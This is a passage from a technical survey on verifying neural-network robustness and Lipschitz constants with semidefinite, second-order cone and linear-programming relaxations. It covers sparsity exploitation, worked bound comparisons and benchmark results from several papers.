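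The TSSOS method exploits this second kind of sparsity. *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) describes its graph, whose nodes are now monomials. Two monomials are joined if their product occurs in the problem or is the square of a monomial. The cliques of this graph define blocks within the moment matrix. CS-TSSOS combines both kinds of sparsity. It first divides the variables into cliques, then looks for term sparsity inside each one.

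The ReLU equation $y(y - a^\top x - b) = 0$ contains $y$ and every input with a nonzero weight, so these variables form one clique in the correlative graph. But its only monomials are $y^2$, $y\,x_j$ and $y$. Unlike correlative sparsity, term sparsity can use the absence of products of two different inputs.

### The largest clique sets the cost

A clique of $\tau$ variables has a moment matrix of side $\binom{\tau+d}{d}$, the dense formula with $\tau$ in place of $n$:

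| Variables in the clique | Side at order 1 | Side at order 2 | Side at order 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,326 | 23,426 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 |
| 785 | 786 | 309,291 | 81,240,436 |

Each clique adds a block, so for cliques of the same size, the total number of matrix entries grows in proportion to the number of cliques. The number of entries grows much faster with clique size. At order two, doubling $\tau$ multiplies a block's side by nearly four and its number of entries by nearly sixteen.

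Nie and colleagues timed the dense and sparse relaxations on a laptop with 18 GB of memory. They used random convex problems, on which both relaxations are exact, so the comparison concerns only time and memory. At order two, with 30 variables in overlapping groups of five, the sparse relaxation took 0.15 seconds and the dense one took 1,928.5 seconds. With 50 variables, the dense relaxation ran out of memory, while the sparse one took 0.26 seconds. Increasing the number of variables from 20 to 100 in groups of five raised the sparse time from 0.10 to 0.67 seconds. With 100 variables in groups of ten, the sparse relaxation took 6.96 seconds.

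A single constraint can undo this reduction in matrix size. The chain of 100 variables has 99 cliques of two, and its order-two matrices have 3,564 entries in total. Adding one constraint on the sum of all 100 variables turns the whole problem into one clique, whose matrix has more than 26 million entries.

Fully connected networks have such constraints at every neuron. In the Lipschitz problem for a digit classifier, the condition on one slope $v$ in the first hidden layer,

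$$(v - \tfrac12)(a^\top x + b) \ge 0,$$

involves $v$ and all 784 pixels. The clique therefore has at least 785 variables, however few neurons the layer has, and its second-order moment matrix has side 309,291 or more. Chen and colleagues conclude that the standard sparse hierarchy cannot be used at order two on real networks, even with a single hidden layer.

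## The first-order relaxation of the margin problem

The second-order relaxation is too large to solve for a digit classifier, but a standard solver can handle the first-order one. Raghunathan and colleagues derived the first-order relaxation in 2018 by starting from a rank-one matrix, without using the language of moments.

### From a rank-one matrix to a semidefinite program

Take a network with one hidden layer, inputs $x$ and activations $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and leave out the biases. Stack the constant 1, the inputs and the activations into a vector $v = (1, x, z)$ and multiply it by its transpose:

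$$P = vv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x^\top & z^\top \\ x & xx^\top & xz^\top \\ z & zx^\top & zz^\top \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix contains every monomial of degree up to two in $x$ and $z$. Write $P[z]$ for the block that holds $z$, $P[xz^\top]$ for the block that holds $xz^\top$, and so on. If each input lies between $l$ and $u$, the margin problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\ \ & c^\top P[z] \\
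\text{subject to}\ \ & P[z] \ge 0,\quad P[z] \ge W P[x],\quad \mathrm{diag}\,P[zz^\top] = \mathrm{diag}(W P[xz^\top]),\\
& \mathrm{diag}\,P[xx^\top] \le (l+u)\,P[x] - l\,u,\\
& P[1] = 1,\quad P \succeq 0,\quad \mathrm{rank}\,P = 1,
\end{aligned}$$

where products of vectors again apply coordinate by coordinate. The last line forces $P$ to have the form $vv^\top$. Every condition except the one on the rank is convex, so Raghunathan and colleagues drop the rank condition and solve the SDP that remains. Its value is an upper bound on the true margin.

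The result is the order-one moment relaxation. The rows and columns of $P$ are indexed by the monomials of degree at most one, namely 1, the inputs and the activations, so $P$ is the moment matrix $M_1(y)$. All the constraints have degree one or two, so at this order each localising matrix is a single number, and its sign condition is one of the linear constraints on $P$. For a QCQP, this relaxation is also called *Shor's relaxation*. If an optimal $P$ has rank one, it describes an actual run of the network and the bound is exact.

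For a deeper network, $v$ also includes the other layers' activations, and each layer has its own ReLU constraints. Raghunathan and colleagues also use interval arithmetic to bound every hidden activation, and add these bounds as quadratic constraints of the same form as those on the inputs. These extra constraints are redundant in the exact problem, but without them the relaxation failed to certify more than 90% of the test images.

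### What the products add

The usual linear relaxation treats each ReLU separately. If the neuron's input $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the *triangle relaxation* keeps $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge s$ and adds the line

$$z \le \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}.$$

No convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter. The SDP is in fact looser on a single neuron, and a geometric picture from the 2018 paper explains why. Any positive semidefinite $P$ is a table of dot products, with one vector per variable and a unit vector $\vec e$ for the constant 1. The value of $z$ is then the projection $\vec z \cdot \vec e$. The ReLU equation becomes $\vec z \cdot (\vec z - \vec s) = 0$, which puts $\vec z$ on a sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec s$. The largest projection on that sphere gives

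$$z \le \tfrac12\bigl(s + \sqrt{S}\bigr), \qquad S \le (l+u)s - lu,$$

where $S$ is the moment of $s^2$. With $l = -4$ and $u = 1$, the SDP allows $z = 1$ at $s = 0$, while the triangle stops at 0.8. With $l = -4$ and $u = 0$ the neuron is always off, yet the SDP allows $z = \tfrac12$ at $s = -1$.

The SDP gains its advantage when several neurons share inputs. Return to the network with $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ on the box of radius $\varepsilon$, where the largest value of $z_1 + z_2$ is $2\varepsilon$. Both neurons have inputs between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$, so the triangle relaxation gives

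$$z_1 + z_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + 2\varepsilon) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2 + 2\varepsilon) = x_1 + 2\varepsilon \le 3\varepsilon.$$

In the SDP, let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the moments of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$. The sphere argument gives

$$z_1 + z_2 \le x_1 + \tfrac12\bigl(\sqrt{S_1} + \sqrt{S_2}\bigr).$$

The moment of $x_1x_2$ enters $S_1$ with a plus sign and $S_2$ with a minus sign, so it cancels in the sum. $S_1 + S_2$ is therefore twice the sum of the moments of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, which is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. The optimum is $S_1 = S_2 = 2\varepsilon^2$, which gives the bound $(1+\sqrt2)\,\varepsilon \approx 2.41\varepsilon$. The triangle relaxation has no entry for $x_1x_2$ and in effect allows $S_1$ and $S_2$ both to be $4\varepsilon^2$, which no input can achieve. The neurons in a second hidden layer would share $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the same way, and the product $z_1z_2$ of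 two different neurons would have the same role as $x_1x_2$.

The gap between the linear and SDP bounds grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider $d$ inputs between $-1$ and $1$, $m$ hidden neurons with random weights $\pm1$, and the sum of all activations as the objective. The linear bound is at least $\tfrac12 md$, because at $x = 0$ the triangle relaxation allows every neuron to output $d/2$. With high probability, the SDP bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d + d\sqrt m$. When $m = d$, the ratio of the linear bound to the SDP bound grows at least as fast as $\sqrt d$.

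### The measurements of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three fully connected MNIST networks, none trained with this SDP in mind. Grad-NN was trained to keep a bound on its gradient small, LP-NN was trained to make a linear relaxation tight, and PGD-NN was trained on images produced by the PGD attack. The table gives results as shares of 1,000 test images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

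| | Grad-NN | LP-NN | PGD-NN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neurons in the hidden layers | 500 | 500 | 200, 100, 50 |
| Certified by the SDP | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Certified by the linear relaxation | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Certified by the gradient bound | 65% | 7% | – |
| Correct under the PGD attack | 85% | 82% | 91% |

The two older certificates worked only on the networks trained for them, and the SDP certified more images even on those networks. The linear relaxation is tight when few ReLUs can switch between on and off. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden neurons in LP-NN could switch, compared with 75% in Grad-NN.

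Some of the images that the SDP failed to certify may not be robust. After the PGD attack, the true class led by an average of 1.2 on these images and 4.5 on the certified ones, so a stronger attack might have succeeded on some of the uncertified images. The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, and the linear program took about five.

### Splitting the matrix by layers

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2021) makes two changes to this SDP. The first adds the upper line of each triangle as a linear constraint on $P$. This fixes the SDP's weakness on single neurons and makes the new bound at least as tight as those from the old SDP and the triangle relaxation. The added constraint also forces the output of an always-off neuron to zero, so its row and column can be removed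 without changing the bound.

They then replaced $P$ with one matrix for each pair of adjacent layers, over the vector $(1, h_i, h_{i+1})$. Each ReLU constraint links only adjacent layers, so these pairs are the cliques of a chain. Consecutive matrices must have the same moments for the layer they share. The split leaves the bound unchanged, as it does for any order-one relaxation on chordal cliques.

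How much this saves depends on the network's shape. In the 784–200–100–50 digit network, the single matrix of side 1,135 becomes three matrices of sides 985, 301 and 151, so the largest block is only slightly smaller than the full matrix. With ten hidden layers of 100 neurons behind the same input, the full matrix would have side 1,785, but the largest block would have side 885 and the other nine only 201. Each further layer of 100 neurons would add one more block of side 201, so memory grows more slowly with depth than with width.

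The agreement conditions also add computation, because their number grows with the square of the layer width. A variant by Batten and colleagues reduces this computation by requiring agreement only on the first moments of the shared layer. Its bound is weaker than the full version's but at least as tight as the triangle relaxation's.

Batten and colleagues reported that their method was an order of magnitude faster than the 2018 SDP and certified more images. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) also found a speed-up when they ran both methods on two deep MNIST networks. The time per image fell from 6,717 to 559 seconds on the network with layers of 100 neurons, and from 48,817 to 906 seconds on the one with layers of 200. However, the split does not tighten the bound, and Boyer and colleagues note that the SDP bound gets looser as networks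 get deeper.

Further cuts can tighten the relaxation. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, multiply pairs of valid linear inequalities. The products are valid quadratic inequalities, which are linear in the entries of the layer matrices. There are too many to include at once, so Lan and colleagues add them in rounds.

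### Solving the dual without storing the matrix

Interior-point methods, the standard way to solve SDPs, are impractical for convolutional networks because their memory use grows like $n^4$ for $n$ neurons. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020) estimates that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes. The paper's method, SDP-FO, works on the dual problem and never stores the SDP's matrix.

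The dual multiplies every constraint by a nonnegative number and adds it to the objective, which at any actual run of the network can only raise the value. Let $\lambda$ be the vector of these multipliers, rescale the inputs and activations to lie between $-1$ and $1$, and write $w$ for the vector of all of them with a 1 in front. The sum is a quadratic function of the form

$$a(\lambda) + \tfrac12\, w^\top M(\lambda)\, w.$$

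Suppose that a vector $\kappa$ of nonnegative numbers makes $\mathrm{diag}(\kappa) - M(\lambda)$ positive semidefinite. Then, because $w_i^2 \le 1$,

$$a(\lambda) + \tfrac12\, w^\top M(\lambda)\, w \ \le\ a(\lambda) + \tfrac12 \sum_i \kappa_i w_i^2 \ \le\ a(\lambda) + \tfrac12 \sum_i \kappa_i,$$

and the right-hand side bounds the margin. If the matrix is not positive semidefinite and its smallest eigenvalue is $-\delta$, adding $\delta$ to every $\kappa_i$ repairs it. So every nonnegative choice of $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ gives a valid bound, and gradient steps can improve the bound without any semidefinite constraint. The solver may stop at any time, for the same reason that any feasible sum-of-squares identity is a proof.

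Each step needs only the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix and its eigenvector. The Lanczos algorithm approximates both from products of the matrix with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Memory therefore grows linearly with the number of activations. For the final bound, Dathathri and colleagues compute the eigenvalue with a non-iterative method, because an approximation could make the certificate invalid. On a large convolutional network, this computation takes five minutes, while a Lanczos step takes 0.2 seconds.

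With the same activation bounds, the dual has the same optimal value as the 2018 SDP, and better bounds improve both. On PGD-NN, SDP-FO certified 91.0% of 500 test images, compared with 82% for the 2018 SDP, while 93.4% withstood the PGD attack. Dathathri and colleagues attribute most of the gain over 2018 to replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN, which propagates linear bounds through the network.

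SDP-FO also reached networks that the interior-point solver could not load. On a convolutional MNIST network with about 10,000 activations, trained to resist attacks but not to be easy to verify, it certified 87.8% of images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The linear relaxation certified 0.4%, and 95.2% survived PGD. On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes, SDP-FO certified 39.6% of images at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the linear relaxation certified 5.8%, and 53.0% survived PGD. A run took up to three hours on one graphics processor.

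On a CIFAR-10 network with twice as many activations, SDP-FO certified 32.8% of images, while 64.0% survived PGD. The gap between the certified and PGD figures had grown from 13 to 31 percentage points, and it grew further in preliminary experiments on larger networks. Memory was no longer the obstacle at this size, but the bounds were getting loose. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoided the solver differently, by building a bound derived from an SDP into linear bound propagation.

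The SDP can also handle quadratic objectives directly, which linear methods cannot. Dathathri and colleagues used this to bound the squared reconstruction error of an image decoder whose hidden code varies within a box. SDP-FO certified half of the test images at a radius about 50 times as large as was possible with interval arithmetic.

### One program for all classes

With one SDP per wrong class, a data set of a hundred classes needs 99 per image. Boyer and colleagues replace them with a single problem. They add a variable $\beta_j$ for each wrong class $j$ and maximise

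$$\sum_j \beta_j\,(\text{score of class } j) \;-\; (\text{score of the true class}), \qquad \beta_j^2 = \beta_j, \quad \sum_j \beta_j = 1.$$

The constraints select exactly one wrong class, so the maximum is the worst margin over all wrong classes. The problem is still a QCQP, and its order-one relaxation adds only one row and column per class to the matrix of the last two hidden layers. But after relaxation the $\beta_j$ can take fractional values and blend several classes, which may loosen the bound. Boyer and colleagues add cuts to limit this.

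They also remove neurons that are active throughout the box by writing each as a linear function of earlier layers. This creates products between non-adjacent layers, which have no entries in the split matrices. They replace these products with linear bounds, which again loosens the relaxation somewhat.

The table compares the combined program with the layer-wise SDP of Batten and colleagues, with and without a tenth of the cuts of Lan and colleagues. Each entry gives the share of correctly classified images that were certified and the mean time per image for all classes together. The radii were 0.026, 0.015 and 0.001.

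| Network | Combined program | Layer-wise SDP | Layer-wise SDP with cuts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, layers of 100 | 25 of 96; 5,896 s | 41 of 96; 559 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s |
| MNIST, layers of 200 | 71 of 100; 5,054 s | 56 of 100; 906 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 121 of 139; 2,091 s | 72,136 s (one image) | 92,776 s (one image) |

With ten classes, the combined program was ten times slower than the plain layer-wise SDP on the smaller network and certified fewer images. On the larger network it was still slower but certified 15 more images, probably because a single program leaves time for many more cuts. On the CIFAR-100 network, which has a hundred classes, it took 35 minutes per image instead of 20 hours, though that network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly.

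### Keeping only some of the products

Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, published in October, give up the large semidefinite matrix altogether. They start from the triangle relaxation and add variables for a few selected products of three kinds:

- *cross-layer* products of a neuron with a neuron (or input) of the layer before;
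- *current-layer* products of two neurons in the same layer;
- *previous-layer* products of two neurons, or two inputs, in the layer before.

For a selected product $ab$, the variable $p_{ab}$ has to satisfy two sets of constraints. The first is the *McCormick envelope*, four linear inequalities that follow from the bounds on $a$ and $b$. The second is the 2-by-2 minor of $P$ that belongs to the pair,

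$$\begin{pmatrix} p_{aa} & p_{ab} \\ p_{ab} & p_{bb} \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p_{aa},\,p_{bb} \ge 0, \quad p_{ab}^2 \le p_{aa}\,p_{bb},$$

together with $p_{aa} \ge a^2$ and $p_{bb} \ge b^2$. These constraints make the problem a *second-order cone program* (SOCP), which is much cheaper to solve than an SDP with a large matrix. The ReLU equation $z_j^2 = \sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i z_j$ still involves products that the method has not selected. A single residual variable with interval bounds stands for their sum.

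In the main experiments, Maleki and colleagues keep at most 32 products per hidden layer and choose them separately for each image and wrong class. They favour neurons with a wide range of possible inputs and a strong influence on the margin.

The three upper bounds on the margin satisfy

$$\text{true margin} \le \text{SDP} \le \text{SOCP} \le \text{LP},$$

provided that all three use the same bounds on the variables and that the SDP includes every linear constraint of the SOCP. The last inequality holds because the SOCP only adds constraints to the triangle relaxation. The middle one holds because every 2-by-2 minor of a positive semidefinite matrix is itself positive semidefinite. The converse is false. For the sum of pairwise products of three signs, the minors allow every pair to disagree at once and give a bound of $-3$, while the full order-one matrix gives $-\tfrac32$.

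The original 2018 SDP does not meet the condition, since it lacks the upper line of the triangle relaxation and can be looser than the LP. Adding products to the selection never worsens the SOCP bound, but replacing one product with another may worsen it.

Suppose the SOCP for the two-neuron network keeps every product. The ReLU equation gives $z_1^2 \le p_{x_1z_1} + p_{x_2z_1}$, and the envelopes bound the two terms on the right by $\varepsilon z_1$ and $-\varepsilon z_1 + 2\varepsilon x_2 + 2\varepsilon^2$. Hence $z_1^2 \le 2\varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon x_2$. By the same argument $z_2^2 \le 2\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon x_2$, so $z_1 + z_2$ is at most $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. Adding the triangle lines and envelopes to the SDP does not change its value for this network.

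| Method | Bound on $z_1 + z_2$ | Certifies the origin for $\varepsilon$ below |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exact | $2\varepsilon$ | 0.500 |
| SDP | $2.414\,\varepsilon$ | 0.414 |
| SOCP with all products | $2.828\,\varepsilon$ | 0.354 |
| LP | $3\varepsilon$ | 0.333 |

On a Grad-NN network with 500 hidden neurons, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the LP certified 12.31% of the images, the SOCP 52.31% and the SDP 86.15%; 90.00% survived PGD. The SOCP took 0.31 minutes per image, and the SDP took 328.98 minutes. The selected products recovered a little over half of the difference between the LP and the SDP in about a thousandth of the SDP's time.

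The SOCP also runs on convolutional networks. On four MNIST networks trained to be certifiable at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it certified between 69.67% and 94.67% of 300 images, within three percentage points of the share that withstood PGD attacks on each network. It took 43.3 seconds per image on average, and α,β-CROWN did about equally well in similar time. Training for certifiability keeps most ReLUs from switching, which helps any relaxation. When Maleki and colleagues raised the radius to 0.15 on two of these networks, the certified share dropped to about 8%, although a third of the images withstood PGD.

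The three relaxations require very different amounts of computation, so it makes sense to use the most demanding one rarely. CORE, the cascade that Maleki and colleagues propose, checks the wrong classes one at a time. For each class it solves the LP, then the SOCP, then the SDP, and moves to the next class as soon as one of them gives a negative bound. If the SDP fails on any class, CORE stops immediately without certifying the image. CORE therefore certifies at least as many images as the SDP alone.

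On Grad-NN, CORE certified the same 86.15% as the baseline, in 70.61 minutes per image instead of 328.98. A variant with a faster SDP stage took 45.06 minutes, 86.30% less than the baseline. The baseline was slow, however. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues reported about 25 minutes per image for their SDP on a network of the same design.

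## A linear-programming hierarchy for Lipschitz constants

A single Lipschitz constant can apply to a whole test set, but the objective of the Lipschitz problem has degree $m+1$ for a network with $m$ hidden layers. When $m \ge 2$, this degree is too high for the first-order moment matrix. LiPopt, by Latorre and colleagues, bounds the objective with a hierarchy of linear programs (LPs), because commercial solvers handle much larger LPs than SDPs.

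### The norm-gradient polynomial

If the neurons of layer $i$ have slopes $u_i$, then by the chain rule a small change $t$ of the network's input changes the score by

$$p(t,u) = c^\top \mathrm{diag}(u_m) A_m \cdots \mathrm{diag}(u_1) A_1\, t.$$

This is the objective of the Lipschitz problem, and Latorre and colleagues call it the *norm-gradient polynomial*. They let every slope range freely over $[0,1]$:

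$$L \le \max\ \{\, p(t,u) : -1 \le t \le 1,\ 0 \le u_i \le 1 \,\}.$$

Free slopes allow smooth activations such as ELU and also remove the input, the biases and the hidden activations from the problem. For a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons, this leaves 884 variables, one per pixel and one per hidden neuron.

Leaving the slopes free can loosen the bound. In the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$, one neuron is active for $x > 1$ and the other for $x < -1$, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. With free slopes $v_1$ and $v_2$, the polynomial $p = t(v_1 + v_2)$ has a maximum of 2. The exact slope encoding of Chen and colleagues gives 1.

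Even with free slopes, the maximum is MAXSNP-hard to compute for a single hidden layer, as Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) prove in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to arbitrary accuracy.

For a small box of inputs, interval arithmetic can restore part of the lost information. It bounds each neuron's input, which restricts the neuron's slope $u$ to an interval $[l, r]$ inside $[0,1]$. Rescaling $u$ to $(u-l)/(r-l)$ gives a problem of the same form. On random networks, Latorre and colleagues found that the resulting local Lipschitz bounds were clearly lower than the global one.

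### Krivine's certificate

Replacing each $t_j$ by $(t_j+1)/2$ puts all $n$ variables in $[0,1]$. Call them $s_1, \dots, s_n$. Every product of factors $s_j$ and $1 - s_j$ is nonnegative on this cube, and so is every sum of such products with nonnegative weights. Krivine's theorem gives a converse: if $\lambda - p$ is strictly positive on the cube, then

$$\lambda - p = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} w_{\alpha\beta} \prod_{j=1}^n s_j^{\alpha_j}(1-s_j)^{\beta_j}$$

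for finitely many weights $w_{\alpha\beta} \ge 0$. To search for such an identity, LiPopt fixes a maximum degree $k$ for the products and expands both sides. Equating the coefficients of each monomial gives linear equations in $\lambda$ and the weights, so minimising $\lambda$ is an LP. Its value $\theta_k$ is a valid upper bound on $L$ at every degree. It never increases with $k$, and it converges to the maximum of $p$ over the cube, which may itself be larger than $L$.

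The smallest case has one input and one neuron, both with weight 1. Then $p = tv$, and with $s = (t+1)/2$ this becomes $2sv - v$. At degree two it is enough to consider four products:

$$\lambda - 2sv + v = w_1(1-s)(1-v) + w_2\,s(1-v) + w_3(1-s)v + w_4\,sv.$$

Comparing coefficients gives $w_1 = w_2 = \lambda$, $w_3 = \lambda + 1$ and $w_4 = \lambda - 1$. The weights are nonnegative exactly when $\lambda \ge 1$, so $\theta_2 = 1$, the true maximum.

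These weights are the values of $\lambda - p$ at the four corners of the square. *Handelman's hierarchy for the maximum stable set problem* (2013) gives the same identity for any number of variables, if no variable in the polynomial has a power above one. The norm-gradient polynomial meets this condition because each of its terms contains one entry of $t$ and one slope per layer. LiPopt is therefore exact by degree $n$, but this certificate has $2^n$ products, one for each corner of the cube.

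On other problems, Krivine's certificate may not be exact at any finite level. Weisser, Lasserre and Toh (2016) note in *Sparse-BSOS* that LP hierarchies of this kind cannot converge in finitely many steps on an important class of convex problems. If the optimum lies in the interior of the cube, every product in the certificate is strictly positive there, but an exact certificate would need $\lambda - p$ to be zero at that point.

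### A network that needs degree three

Four neurons are enough to show what a higher degree adds. The network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2)$$

equals $|x_1+x_2| + |x_1-x_2|$, which is twice the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, and its norm-gradient polynomial,

$$p = (v_1 - v_3)(t_1+t_2) + (v_2 - v_4)(t_1-t_2),$$

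has the same maximum. Multiplied out, $p$ has eight terms of the form $vt$ or $-vt$. With $s = (t+1)/2$, the degree-two identities

$$s - vt = s(1-v) + (1-s)v, \qquad (1-s) + vt = (1-s)(1-v) + sv$$

bound $vt$ by $s$ and $-vt$ by $1-s$. Each $t_i$ occurs twice with each sign, so its four terms add up to at most $2s_i + 2(1-s_i) = 2$, and the total bound is 4.

Degree two cannot give a better bound than 4. Suppose that every $s$ and $v$ is 0 or 1 with probability one half, and that the $s$ and $v$ in each term are always equal if the term has a plus sign and always different if it has a minus sign. Each of the eight terms then averages $\tfrac12$, so $p$ averages 4. No joint distribution of all six variables has these properties, but products of degree two cannot rule it out because they involve only two variables at a time.

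A product of degree three can combine both inputs with a neuron. For the first neuron,

$$2s_1s_2 - v_1(t_1+t_2) = 2s_1s_2(1-v_1) + 2(1-s_1)(1-s_2)v_1,$$

so its contribution is at most $2s_1s_2$. The same argument bounds the other three contributions by $2s_1(1-s_2)$, $2(1-s_1)(1-s_2)$ and $2(1-s_1)s_2$. The four bounds add up to exactly 2, hence $\theta_3 = 2$.

Shor's relaxation gives a bound between those of the two LPs on this network. It replaces $t_1$ and $t_2$ with unit vectors and maximizes $\|t_1+t_2\| + \|t_1-t_2\|$, which gives $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 8.

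### Depth and the lowest usable degree

A certificate of degree $k$ contains no monomial of higher degree. The norm-gradient polynomial has terms of degree $m+1$, so for $k \le m$ no choice of $\lambda$ and the weights can satisfy the identity. The LP is then infeasible and $\theta_k = \infty$. One hidden layer requires degree 2, two require degree 3, and each further layer raises the minimum by one. (A moment relaxation of order $d$ reaches degree $2d$, so its order has to rise only with every second layer.)

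The number of products of degree at most $k$ is $\binom{2n+k}{k}$, because each variable supplies two factors. For MNIST with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues give figures of about 1.5 million for degree 2 and 930 million for degree 3. With hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, the minimum degree is 3, for which the formula gives about 2.2 billion.

### Reading the cliques off the network

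Weisser and colleagues proved a sparse form of Krivine's theorem. If the variables split into cliques with the running intersection property, and each term of $p$ uses variables from only one clique, then a positive $\lambda - p$ has a certificate in which every product also uses variables from only one clique. LiPopt takes its cliques from the network's graph, whose edges are the nonzero weights. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has its own clique, which contains that neuron and every earlier neuron or input with a path to it. Each term of $p$ corresponds to one path through the network ending at one of these last-layer neurons, so all its variables belong to that neuron's clique.

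With free slopes, the only constraints are bounds on single variables, so the cliques depend on the objective alone.

Write $n_0$ for the number of inputs and $n_i$ for the number of neurons in hidden layer $i$. Latorre and colleagues derive these growth rates:

| Network | Size of the largest clique | Number of products at degree $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $n_0 + \dots + n_{m-1} + 1$ | $O\bigl(n\,(n_0 + \dots + n_{m-1} + 1)^{k-1}\bigr)$ |
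| Pruned, at most $r$ connections from each neuron to the layer before | $O(r^{m+1})$ | $O(n_m\, r^{(m+1)k})$ |
| Convolutional, fixed number of channels | $O((m+1)^3)$ | $O(n_m\,(m+1)^{3k})$ |

Depth enlarges the cliques and also raises the lowest usable $k$. With $k = m+1$, the exponent for a pruned network is $(m+1)^2$. That estimate is too high when neurons share many of their inputs. Convolutional layers give much smaller cliques because the neurons that feed a given neuron form a pyramid. With 3 × 3 filters, one channel and two hidden layers, a clique has $1 + 9 + 25 = 35$ variables.

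In a fully connected network the cliques overlap almost completely. With 784 pixels and 100 neurons, each clique consists of all the pixels and one neuron. Only products that mix different neurons disappear, about 1% of all products at degree 2 and 3.5% at degree 3. One could instead let the cliques share the 100 neurons and give each pixel its own clique. These cliques also have the running intersection property and reduce the count at degree 3 from about 890 million to 34 million, though the bound may change.

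When weights are missing, LiPopt's cliques may violate the running intersection property. Suppose that three neurons of the last hidden layer receive input from the pairs $\{a,b\}$, $\{b,c\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ of the layer before. The third clique shares $a$ and $c$ with the first two, but neither of those contains both. The LP values are then still valid bounds, but they may not converge to the maximum of $p$. Making the graph chordal would restore the convergence guarantee but enlarge the cliques, and Latorre and colleagues keep the original ones.

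### Results on sparse networks

Latorre and colleagues compare LiPopt with Shor's relaxation of the same free-slope problem and with LipSDP, a semidefinite method for Euclidean distance. For one hidden layer, Shor's relaxation is the gradient bound that Raghunathan and colleagues used to train Grad-NN. Latorre and colleagues extend it to two hidden layers by adding a variable for every product of slopes from different layers, although it is commonly believed to work only for one. Converting LipSDP's bound to per-pixel distance multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for MNIST.

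The first tests used random networks with one or two hidden layers, ten for each combination of width and sparsity. Sampling the gradient at 50,000 points gave a lower bound for reference. At the lowest usable degree, LiPopt was competitive with the SDP, especially with two hidden layers. At the next degree, it gave better bounds than the SDP in every configuration. Its running time depended heavily on the number of connections, while the SDP's depended only on the size of the network. As networks grew with a fixed number of connections per neuron, LiPopt became faster than the SDP and its bounds became tighter than the SDP's.

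They also trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and pruned 95% of its weights without loss of accuracy. The bounds for the score of the digit 8 were as follows, where LiPopt-$k$ is the LP of degree $k$.

| Method | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---:|
| Sampling (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LiPopt-4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt-3 | 94.6 |
| Shor's relaxation | 98.8 |
| Product of layer constants | 691.5 |

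The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so LiPopt-4 overestimates it by at most 5%, and the SDP by at most 17%.

### Results as connections are added

Chen and colleagues ran LiPopt on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, using random networks whose weights lie in a band around the diagonal. A larger band value means more connections. Each entry gives the bound for one network and the time the solver took.

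| Network | Band | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 | Sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 inputs, 80 neurons | 20 | 1.55; 2 s | 1.43; 128 s | 1.05 |
| | 40 | 2.86; 10 s | out of memory | 1.56 |
| | 80 | 4.68; 71 s | out of memory | 1.86 |
| 40 inputs, layers of 40 and 10 | 20 | 0.56; 4 s | 0.29; 322 s | 0.20 |
| | 40 | 1.68; 5 s | 0.85; 28,034 s | 0.48 |
| | 80 | 3.57; 6 s | out of memory | 0.62 |

With two hidden layers, degree 3 is the lowest that gives any bound. On the most connected of these networks, that bound is almost six times the sampled value. Degree 4 roughly halves the bound on the networks where it runs, but it already takes nearly eight hours with a band of 40.

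Wang and colleagues tested LiPopt on fully connected MNIST networks with one hidden layer. Their SDP for this case is essentially the one that Latorre and colleagues used as a baseline.

| Hidden neurons | Sampling | SDP | LiPopt-2 | Product of layer constants |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 175.24 | 185.18; 22 s | 259.44; 1,572 s | 578.54 |
| 256 | 306.98 | 425.04; 71 s | 1,011.65; 2,690 s | 2,697.38 |

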